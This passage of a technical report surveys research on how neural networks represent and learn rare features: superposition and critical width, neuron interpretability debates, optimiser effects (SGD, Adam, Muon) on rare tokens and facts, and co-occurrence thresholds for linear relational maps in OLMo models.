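The gap between decoders matters more when many features are active at once. According to results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear decoder that works for every combination of k active features needs a layer width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the activations needs a width roughly proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor, if the feature directions are suitably arranged. A layer may therefore represent features that a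 linear decoder recovers poorly.

A layer can lose information that no decoder can recover. With three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the ReLU decoder is exact as long as only one is active. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the layer's output when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

### Partial and full representation

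Guo and colleagues trained the toy model at a larger scale, usually with n = 10,000 features. All features had the same importance, and active features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. They trained the models on new random inputs at every step until the loss stopped falling.

When all features were equally frequent, narrow models gave one group of features vectors with lengths around 1 and the rest vectors with lengths near zero. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. The features were statistically identical, so their frequencies can't explain which ones a model dropped. Wider models represented more features, until at a critical width the two groups merged and the model represented every feature (full representation). Even in the partial phase, models represented more features than they had dimensions.

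The critical width is the width above which the benefit of keeping another feature outweighs the interference it causes. The loss from leaving a feature out is the same at any width, but the interference from keeping it falls as the layer gets wider, because directions in a wider space overlap less. If features far outnumber the layer's m dimensions and their directions are spread out as well as possible, the average squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m. Interference also depends on Ē, the average number of features active at once. With Ē = 50 and an average signal of 1, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.8 in a layer with 100 dimensions and about 0.26 in one with 1,000.

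To stop interference from setting off thousands of absent features, the model also needs negative biases, which weaken the features that are present. This adds a logarithm to the result. Guo and colleagues find that the critical width is of order

Ē ln(n/Ē)

With 10,000 features, this is about 69 dimensions for Ē = 10 and about 265 for Ē = 50. The formula gives only the approximate scale of the boundary. The trained models with Ē = 50 had full representation at widths of 350 and above.

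The total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. With Ē = 50, increasing the number of features from 10,000 to a million raises the scale only from 265 to about 495. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few non-zero values from a small number of measurements.

Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from the features that the model leaves out, so a moderate increase in width helps little. Above it, the loss comes from interference and is roughly proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width about halves the loss.

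### Uneven frequencies

Guo and colleagues then let frequencies follow a power law, in which the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−ε). A larger ε makes the frequencies more uneven. Below the critical width, the models tended to keep the more common features and lose the rare ones first. More uneven frequencies also raised the critical width.

Above the critical width, the model represented every feature, but not equally well. Guo and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions each feature occupied, a quantity closely related to capacity that adds up to m across features. Rarer features occupied fewer effective dimensions and had more interference, but their vectors were longer. A likely reason is that a rarer feature needs a more negative bias to block interference, and a longer vector makes up for the signal this bias removes. A feature's vector length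 is therefore a poor measure of how well the model represents it.

A rough extension of their argument shows why the width a feature needs grows slowly as the feature becomes rarer. Leaving out a feature with frequency p adds an error proportional to p. Keeping it adds an error that is also nearly proportional to p, because a rarer feature is less often present to suffer interference or to cause it. The frequencies mostly cancel, and the width at which the feature becomes worth keeping is of order Ē ln(1/p). With Ē = 10, this is about 69 dimensions for a feature present in one input in a thousand and twice that, about 138, for one present in one input in a million.

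Guo and colleagues didn't derive or test this estimate. They made their detailed comparison of vector lengths and dimensions with ε = 0.2, where the most common of 10,000 features is only about six times as frequent as the rarest. Under the 1/n rule for words, it would be 10,000 times as frequent. They also trained models with exponents as high as 2, where frequencies are much more uneven, and found that the distinction between partial and full representation holds only up to an exponent of about 1. Above that, vector lengths change gradually from common features to rare ones, with no clear boundary between the features the model keeps and those it drops.

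The toy model also has as much training data as it needs. A real network may represent a rare feature badly because training stopped before the network learned it, even if the layer was wide enough to represent it.

### Are language models wide enough?

Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so it is hard to calculate which phase the model is in. The largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet allows a very rough estimate. If its roughly 34 million latents corresponded to features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, the critical width would be on the order of 3,500 dimensions at most. Many language models have a width close to this, so the formula can't determine which phase they are in. The number of active latents also depends on how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

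The way loss changes with width provides more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found loss to be inversely related to width in open language models, as the theory predicts for full representation. They also describe how Sarkar and Deka trained narrow language models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width given by the same formula, the narrow models' loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

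These results suggest that ordinary language models have room for most of the features that affect their average loss. They provide less evidence about very rare features, which hardly affect that average. Shi and colleagues add that the fit to language models doesn't establish that interference causes the pattern.

The theory also assumes that features are directions that add together, which Hewitt (2026) gives a new reason to doubt in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. Under the theory's assumption, lengthening a vector should strengthen the same feature, and adding two vectors should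 produce both features. Vectors optimised for steering may not be typical of those a model uses itself, but the result makes it risky to apply the toy model's exact numbers to language models.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Other evidence comes from individual neurons. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains a block called an MLP, which has thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's activation vector, multiplies its own output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

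Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of language models and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other when each one's activity correlated best with the other's. The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many shared ones, which make up a smaller fraction of its neurons. Image models followed the same pattern, while untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend.

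In larger models, the shared neurons also became more selective, with outputs that favoured fewer tokens, while the other neurons remained unselective. The texts that most strongly activated shared neurons increasingly came from specialised domains such as code and mathematics. All the models in this comparison had the same training mixture and the same number of training tokens, so the larger models hadn't seen more code.

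Dravid and colleagues explain this with an allocation rule that resembles reverse water-filling. Each feature has a value w, which reflects both its frequency and its importance. Isolating the feature in a neuron to a degree s brings a benefit of w log(1 + s), so the marginal benefit is w/(1 + s). The network can provide only a limited total amount of isolation. Suppose three features have values of 8, 4 and 1, and the total isolation available is 4. The best allocation is 3, 1 and 0, because the marginal benefit is then 2 for each of the first two features and only 1 for the third. The third feature gets no isolation until the total exceeds 10. In this account, as a network grows, features of lower value begin to get their own neurons, and features that already had their own become better isolated.

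The results fit this account, but they don't directly show what happens to rare concepts, because code and mathematics are specialised without necessarily being rare in the training data. A network can also represent a feature accurately across many neurons without isolating it in one. Still, isolation can make a feature much easier to find. In one test, a single neuron with a match in other models scored 0.98 out of 1 at selecting JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in other models scored 0.09.

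### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In the toy model, the best partner for a rare feature is one that seldom occurs with it, and the two may well be unrelated. For years, researchers took neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things as evidence that real networks work this way. The most famous such neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

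In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples, now sees them as ordinary generalisation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata contends that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, a separate problem that Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak inspection tools. After changes to the design, but not to the network's size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

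Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If Cammarata is right, a language model that is too small might, by analogy, represent a rare nerve agent only as a toxic chemical. Its neurons would then not distinguish that agent from other poisons, unless several broader neurons did so together.

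Some of this disagreement may come from the toy model's assumption that features occur independently. Real concepts are related, and a network can use those relationships. Shi and colleagues describe toy models with correlated features in which training groups related features so that each helps reconstruct the others. Limited width could therefore produce coarse concepts when features are correlated.

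Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The essay drew strong reactions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

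Later studies support parts of Cammarata's argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" for both.

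Shone and Dunlap's result weakens the case that neurons are too mixed to study, but it doesn't mean each fact has its own neuron. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's companion paper, tested how many neurons a model needs at once. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token, excluding one group of neurons that is always in use, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant function, though they accept that some are mixed. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse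 autoencoder latents.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the removal test to 23 open models. With the same permitted rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose about 20-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so describing what a large model does on one token may still involve many neurons.

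Tests based on average loss can also miss important information that weak activations carry about rare concepts. If removing those activations added ten bits of loss whenever a one-in-a-million concept came up, the average would rise by only 0.00001 bits.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The residual stream has more need for compression, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model resembles the residual stream more than the MLP neurons, since it describes many features passing through a narrow layer.

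Mixed neurons are also a poor test of superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain. Two features with perpendicular directions don't interfere, but if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features. Neurons can also become mixed by chance early in training, even when the layer has room for every feature. Researchers therefore have to measure how accurately a decoder can recover a rare feature from the whole layer to find out whether limited width degrades it.

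## Why gradient descent learns common features first

A network can represent common features more strongly than rare ones even when it has room for all of them. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It learns common features faster, so if training stops before the rare ones catch up, the common ones remain more strongly represented.

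### A network with one layer

Consider a network that has to reproduce its input, which consists of independent components that each average zero. The network multiplies each component x by its own weight w. The ideal weight is always 1, and the components don't compete for capacity. The loss is ½(x − wx)², and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises the weight by

η(1 − w)x²

The value x appears twice because a larger x increases both the error and the effect of the weight on the output. On average, x² equals the component's variance, λ. If the steps are small and the weight starts at zero, its value after t steps is

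w(t) = 1 − exp(−ηλt)

A component with a hundredth of another's variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach the same weight. By the time the more variable component reaches 99% of its ideal weight, the less variable one has reached 4.5%.

A higher learning rate can't close this gap. If η exceeds 2/λ for the most variable component, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting and the weight diverges, so the most common features limit how fast the network can learn the rare ones.

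For a rare feature that is either present or absent, the variance almost equals the frequency, so ηλt is roughly η times the number of appearances so far. Each appearance closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, however rare the feature is. In this model, a feature's frequency therefore affects learning only by determining how quickly its appearances accumulate.

The same timing applies when the network predicts something other than its own input. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for a linear model that starts at zero. The weight for each component approaches c/λ, where c is the component's covariance with the target, and by time t it has still covered a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of that distance. A larger covariance raises the final weight but doesn't shorten the time needed to reach half of it.

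In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained linear networks to reproduce more than 100,000 small greyscale patches of photographs. The patches' principal components are uncorrelated pixel patterns ranked by variance. The networks learned the highest-variance components first, so they became sensitive to coarse patterns before fine ones.

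Their main text says each component's learning rate is proportional to its standard deviation, which appears to be a slip for variance. With the standard deviation, a component with a hundredth of the variance would be learned only ten times more slowly, instead of a hundred times. In their Methods, an eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix sets the speed. That eigenvalue is a variance, although they call it a standard deviation there too. The derivation above also gives the variance.

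### Deeper networks learn in stages

Adding layers makes the differences sharper. Suppose the network multiplies the input by two weights in a row. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, they change slowly at first and faster as they grow.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case exactly. If u is the product ab, and s is the strength of the relationship between a pattern in the input and a pattern in the output, then

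τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off at s. The time to learn a relationship is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting point. Saxe and colleagues assume that every direction in the input has the same variance, so in their model frequency can affect the speed only through s.

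For a two-layer network that reproduces its input, the equation becomes du/dt = 2ηλu(1 − u). The table compares the one-layer and two-layer networks when the most variable component reaches 99%. The two-layer network starts with u at 0.1% for every component.

| Variance relative to the most variable component | Learned with one layer | Learned with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 1/10 | 37% | 0.3% |
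| 1/100 | 4.5% | 0.11% |

At this point in training, a one-layer network has partly learned the rarer features, but a two-layer network has hardly begun to, and someone who examined it might conclude that it would never learn them.

Importance also affects learning speed less than it affects the allocation of limited width. Suppose a feature with frequency p changes the correct output by k whenever it is present. Leaving it out adds pk² to the average squared error, but its early growth rate in a two-layer linear network is proportional to pk. To grow as fast as a common feature, a feature that is 100 times rarer needs an effect k that is 100 times larger, which makes its importance, k², 10,000 times greater. Its importance would need to be only 100 times greater for representing either feature to reduce the error equally. These exact numbers assume squared-error loss.

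Real networks are nonlinear, but they can learn in much the same way as linear ones. Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, organised like a family tree, and its learning curves resembled those the linear theory predicts. They warn that the resemblance probably depends on the task.

### Tests on image classifiers

Benjamin and colleagues also studied three networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet18, were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third was a vision transformer. The experimenters showed each network striped patches, rotated them slightly, and measured how much the activations in each layer changed. Their measure of sensitivity to a property θ is

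D = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

where yᵢ is the activation of unit i. If every unit had independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, D would equal the Fisher information.

All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical orientations, as people and many animals are, and the pattern was stronger in deeper layers. Limited capacity doesn't obviously explain this, because the networks had no noise when tested and their internal layers had more units than the images had pixels.

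The one-layer network shows how training alone can produce this pattern. Its sensitivity to a component is w², which early in training is about (ηλt)². For rare features, sensitivity is therefore proportional to the square of frequency, as in Ganguli and Simoncelli's information-maximising population of neurons. Unlike that population, the network has no limit on neurons or spikes. Its differences in sensitivity also shrink as training continues.

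To test whether the training images caused the pattern, Benjamin and colleagues retrained some of the networks on images rotated by 45°. They left out the transformer because retraining it would have taken too much compute. The retrained networks became more sensitive to oblique angles and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical ones, but the pattern didn't rotate completely. The remaining preference for horizontal and vertical angles came from the architecture. Benjamin and colleagues found that one common design, which pools signals from overlapping regions of a rectangular grid, favours those angles.

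Colour is a cleaner test because a rectangular grid shouldn't favour any hue. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed the frequencies of hues in ImageNet. When the experimenters retrained it on images with every hue shifted by 90°, the peaks of sensitivity shifted too. This is good evidence that training data statistics shape the representation, although each result comes from a single trained network.

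A network might also learn common features first because they provide more information about the correct labels. To separate the two effects, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle. The most common angle appeared three times as often as the rarest. They randomly deleted labels, more often for the common angles, until the dataset contained equal information about each angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

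However, even with information equalized, the most common angle kept at least about two and a half times as many correct labels as the rarest, according to the formula in the paper's Methods. The test therefore shows that information alone doesn't determine sensitivity, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing an angle more often from the effect of having more correct labels for it.

### What people recognise fastest

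Linear networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the highest-variance principal components of their input first. If brains also favour high-variance features, people might recognise those features more quickly. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested this with an 11-layer network that learned from 10,000 images without labels or gradient descent. Each layer kept the highest-variance principal components of its input.

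For each of the 50 highest-variance channels in the last layer, Passi and colleagues collected images that produced very high or very low activations. Participants saw a group of 24 such images and chose which of two other groups matched it. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% when the channels came from an untrained network and 96% when they came from a network trained on a million labelled images.

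The 35 participants whose data Passi and colleagues kept also responded faster to channels with higher variance. The correlation between a channel's variance rank and its average response time was 0.37, so most of the variation in speed had other causes. The experiment left out the other 206 channels in that layer, so it doesn't show how people respond to truly rare features.

### When training stops

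In a linear network that can reproduce its input perfectly, every weight eventually reaches 1 and common features lose their advantage. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, describe this happening in the reconstruction network that Benjamin and colleagues studied. Without a narrow layer or regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), the network's sensitivity profile eventually flattened.

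Jeon and colleagues' network compressed each image of a striped patch into five numbers. After 20,000 training steps, it was still most sensitive to horizontal and vertical angles, which were the most common in its training data. They attribute such persistence to structural limits like the five-number code. But they didn't train the same network without that limit, so the pattern might have faded with more training.

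Regularisation can make the difference permanent. If the one-layer network has a penalty of ½μw² on each weight, the final weight is no longer 1 but

λ/(λ + μ)

With a penalty of μ = 0.0001, a component with a variance of 0.01 reaches 99% of its ideal weight. A component with a variance of 0.0001 reaches only 50%, and one with a variance of 0.000001 reaches 1%, no matter how long training lasts. Benjamin and colleagues used a penalty of this size for their image networks and considered it small, which is true for common features but may not be for rare ones.

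Without regularisation, t steps of training are enough to learn most of any component whose variance is above about 1/(ηt). Doubling the training time halves this threshold. If frequencies follow the 1/n rule, the network then learns about twice as many features, but some rarer ones are always only partly learned when training stops.

But training time alone can be a misleading measure of progress, because the learning rate is usually lowered during training. Benjamin and colleagues trained their image networks for 90 passes through the data and divided the learning rate by ten after every 30. In the one-layer model, progress depends on the sum of the learning rate over all steps, and the first 30 passes contribute 90% of that sum. Another 30 passes at the final rate would add less than 1%, so a rare feature that is half learned late in such a run is likely to stay half learned.

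A classifier may also stop learning a feature once other features are enough to do the task. Benjamin and colleagues note that learning about some properties can slow down for this reason. A rare feature that mostly duplicates what common ones already provide may therefore remain weak.

A weakly learned component can still be represented accurately. If a one-layer network has learned a component to 4.5% of its full strength, a decoder can divide the output by 0.045 and recover the component exactly. Fidelity falls only when something disturbs the activations, such as rounding or interference from other features. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.05, a fully learned feature with a strength of 1 is 20 standard deviations above zero, while one learned to 4.5% is less than one. Slow learning can therefore reduce fidelity in a layer where many features interfere, and a tool that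 detects features by their strong activity may miss a weak one even where fidelity is high.

### Adam and rare words

Benjamin and colleagues trained their image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Language model developers more often use Adam, which divides each weight's update by an estimate of its gradient's recent size. Rare features produce small average gradients, so this division makes their updates larger than they would otherwise be.

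In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

To test whether frequency was responsible, they created the same imbalance in images of handwritten digits. Half the data consisted of the ten original digits, with about 5,000 images each. The other half consisted of about 10,000 new classes with five images each, which they made by adding a kind of barcode to existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. Both methods used the whole dataset at every step, so the gap wasn't caused by small batches missing the rare classes.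 Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped stochastic gradient descent.

Kunstner and colleagues proved how large the difference can be in a simple case where every example of a class is identical. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class with frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt), so a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. They compared this with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

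Adam's correction has the side effect of making models underestimate the probability of rare tokens, according to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026). Training pushes a rare token's predicted probability up sharply when the token appears and down slightly on every other step. With SGD, these pushes balance when the prediction matches the token's true frequency. Adam's estimate of gradient size is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward push the most. As the estimate fades, the downward pushes get larger.

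Kar calculated the result for a version of Adam without momentum, with a token that appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the interval between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both in steps. The predicted probability settles at this fraction of the true frequency:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

The fraction is 77% when κ is 1 and 3.4% when κ is 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change it.

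A small language model trained on artificial data using Adam with a memory of about 20 steps typically gave the rarest tokens a probability of about a fifteenth of their true frequency. With a memory of about 1,000 steps, the probability was about 94% of the true frequency. With SGD, it was about 80%, a shortfall Kar attributes to unfinished training.

The effect is probably small for most tokens in large-scale pretraining. If each batch contains four million tokens and the memory is 20 steps, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that appear less than once per 80 million tokens. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, as in some fine-tuning, the threshold is about once per 80,000. Kar's result concerns a model's output probabilities, so a model could underestimate how often a word occurs and still represent its meaning accurately.

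### Muon and rare facts

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further towards treating common and rare features equally. A layer's gradient is a matrix, which is a sum of patterns that each link a direction in the input to a direction in the output. Common relationships tend to produce stronger patterns. Muon gives all the patterns roughly the same strength before updating the weights.

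Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Muon in the linear model described above. Each weight grows by η per step, regardless of its component's variance, until it reaches its final value of c/λ. In experiments on image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than two related optimisers, especially early in training. All three were about equally accurate on the common classes.

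Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, used different optimisers to train a 160-million-parameter language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. How often each person appeared followed a power law. They then tested the model's recall of details such as birthdays and employers. All the optimisers did well on the most common people. On the rarest, SGD struggled, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

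Muon's advantage over Adam came mainly from the parts of the model that store facts. After 10,000 steps on ordinary web text, the loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the MLPs and the attention weights that carry content between tokens achieved 94% of this improvement. Using it only for the attention weights that determine which tokens the model reads from achieved 9%.

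Learning the strongest patterns first delays learning about rare cases, but it can help a network learn general rules. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained linear networks to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. A network trained with SGD learned the structure shared by all the pairings and also got the other 35 right. A network trained with simplified Muon, which learns all patterns at the same speed, memorised the 14 pairings and failed on the rest.

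The noise from small batches may bring back some of the delay. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that Muon learns strong patterns before weak ones when the gradients are noisy. Muon largely ignores the size of a gradient and keeps its direction, but noise can reverse that direction. If the true gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the sign is correct about 54% of the time, and the average update is about 8% of its full size. If the gradient is ten times weaker, the average update is about 0.8%. Because the average update now shrinks with the gradient, weak patterns take longer to learn.

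Jacobs and Burkholz's experiments support this indirectly. Vision and language models trained with smaller batches had simpler representations, with variation concentrated in fewer directions. The experiments didn't measure what happened to rare concepts, but these produce weak average gradients, so they would probably be among the last to benefit from Muon when batches are small.

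## How many exposures a language model needs

In the one-layer network, each appearance of a feature closed the same fraction of the remaining gap, however rare the feature was. If language models learned facts this way, a fact would need the same number of exposures whatever its share of the training data. Researchers have tested this by counting exposures in real training data and by controlling them in artificial data. In some of their results, learning depends on the number of exposures, but in others it depends strongly on the fact's share of the data.

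### Replacing layers with a linear map

A simple fact links a subject to an object through a relation: Miles Davis (subject) plays (relation) the trumpet (object). Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a language model passes its activations for "Miles Davis" through many nonlinear layers before it predicts "trumpet". A linear relational embedding replaces those layers with a single linear map. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, trace the idea to Paccanaro and Hinton and its use on transformers to Hernandez and colleagues. The map has the form

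o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation vector for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the object. Each entry of W is a slope that describes how much one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. Researchers average these slopes over a few subjects, typically eight, and choose b so that the map fits the model's output for those subjects. The average slopes tend to be too shallow, so researchers multiply them by a factor β to make them steeper. For example, in one dimension with β = 1, if o is 5 when s is 2 and the slope there is 3, the map is 3s − 1.

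The simplest test of such a map is how often it predicts the same token as the model, which is called its faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model.

Causality is a stricter test. Researchers use the map to work out how to change s so that the answer becomes, say, "guitar", then put the changed vector back into the model and check whether the model predicts "guitar". Causality is also harder to inflate than a test of how well the map imitates the model, because a partly trained model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to imitate.

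### Counting co-occurrences

According to Rohweder and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) traced part of the variation between relations to the training data. They studied about 25 factual relations, covering some 10,000 subjects and objects, and searched for these terms in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish enough detail to reconstruct every training batch. This let them count how many times a subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence by any point in training.

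They then fitted linear maps to eight saved versions of two OLMo models, ranging from 41 billion tokens into training to the end of training. They also tested the finished GPT-J, an older model, using counts from its whole training dataset because they didn't have its exact batches.

In the OLMo models, the number of co-occurrences correlated with causality at r = 0.82. The correlation was lower for how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the object appeared (0.59), so seeing the two together seems to matter most. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, causality averaged more than 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues regard as nearly perfectly linear:

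| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

Relations above the threshold had good maps at every stage of training. OLMo-7B's threshold of 2,000 co-occurrences is one per 20 million tokens after 41 billion tokens of training, and one per billion after two trillion. The same count was therefore enough even when its share of the training data was 50 times smaller. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size.

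*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* gives a theoretical reason for such results. When a model has to predict the next token through a narrow layer, training preferentially keeps directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, the two factors multiply, much like frequency and importance. In the general case, the theory describes a subspace of directions, so it doesn't guarantee that each named concept has its own direction.

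### What OLMo knew about stars

The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Yet given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, far better than guessing among the 88 constellations. Causality, however, was only 44%.

The model had therefore learned most of these rare facts, but a single linear map for the whole relation often failed to control its answers. In this report's terms, the map's low score reflects poor detectability and doesn't show poor fidelity. A researcher who used that score to measure the model's knowledge would have badly underestimated it.

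Some facts that seem to lack a linear form may just need a method that uses more training data. Hernandez and colleagues used slopes from a few examples to look for a linear relation between the activations for subjects and the vectors for answer words, and reported that there wasn't one. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), linear probes trained on larger sets of examples recovered those vectors from the activations. In three models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the probes ranked the correct answer first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

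Most relations behaved differently from the stars. In the finished OLMo models, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Sometimes the linear map came before accurate answers. At one point in training, causality was 65% for the relation between foods and their countries, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

### Limits of the correlation

Merullo and colleagues counted frequencies without changing them, whereas experiments that add or remove toxic text do change them. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to capture with a linear map.

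One such difference is how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer. Rohweder and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B prompts such as "Russia is known for" and used a linear tool to estimate what the model was ready to output next. They then checked how highly the tool ranked the model's answer to a question about a specific relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, even though the tool had no information about the relation. The overall frequency of the answer's first token made almost no difference. Co-occurrence could still matter, since seeing a country and its capital together thousands of times is a likely reason the model associates them.

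The scores can also mislead. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university each of 91 people had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that token without identifying any university.

Even an accurate map may capture something broader than the relation it was fitted to. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. They found that the maps extract general properties, such as which country something belongs to, or whether it is a capital city or a dish. A rare relation might therefore get a good linear map because it resembles a common one.

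The thresholds also apply to averages over whole relations, not to single facts. Merullo and colleagues used the maps' scores to predict how often particular terms had appeared in the training data. Their predictions were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time for objects, but only slightly better than guessing the average for subject–object pairs.

It is even less clear what the thresholds mean for an abstract concept such as deception, which has no fixed pair of words to count and can be the subject of a story that never names it. Merullo and colleagues chose factual relations because they are easier to count. France and Paris appear together by name, but a model can associate pilots with men even if the text never pairs the words "pilot" and "man". A concept as common as lying would in any case easily exceed two thousand appearances.

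### Bits per parameter

Linear maps test how easily a fact can be read from a model's activations, but the fact is stored in the model's weights. The amount of information the weights can hold is the model's knowledge capacity, which is different from a feature's capacity in the activations.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge language models can store. They used invented biographies because the number of bits of knowledge in real text is hard to determine. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun, which together take 47.6 bits to specify, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and calculated from the loss how many bits each had stored.

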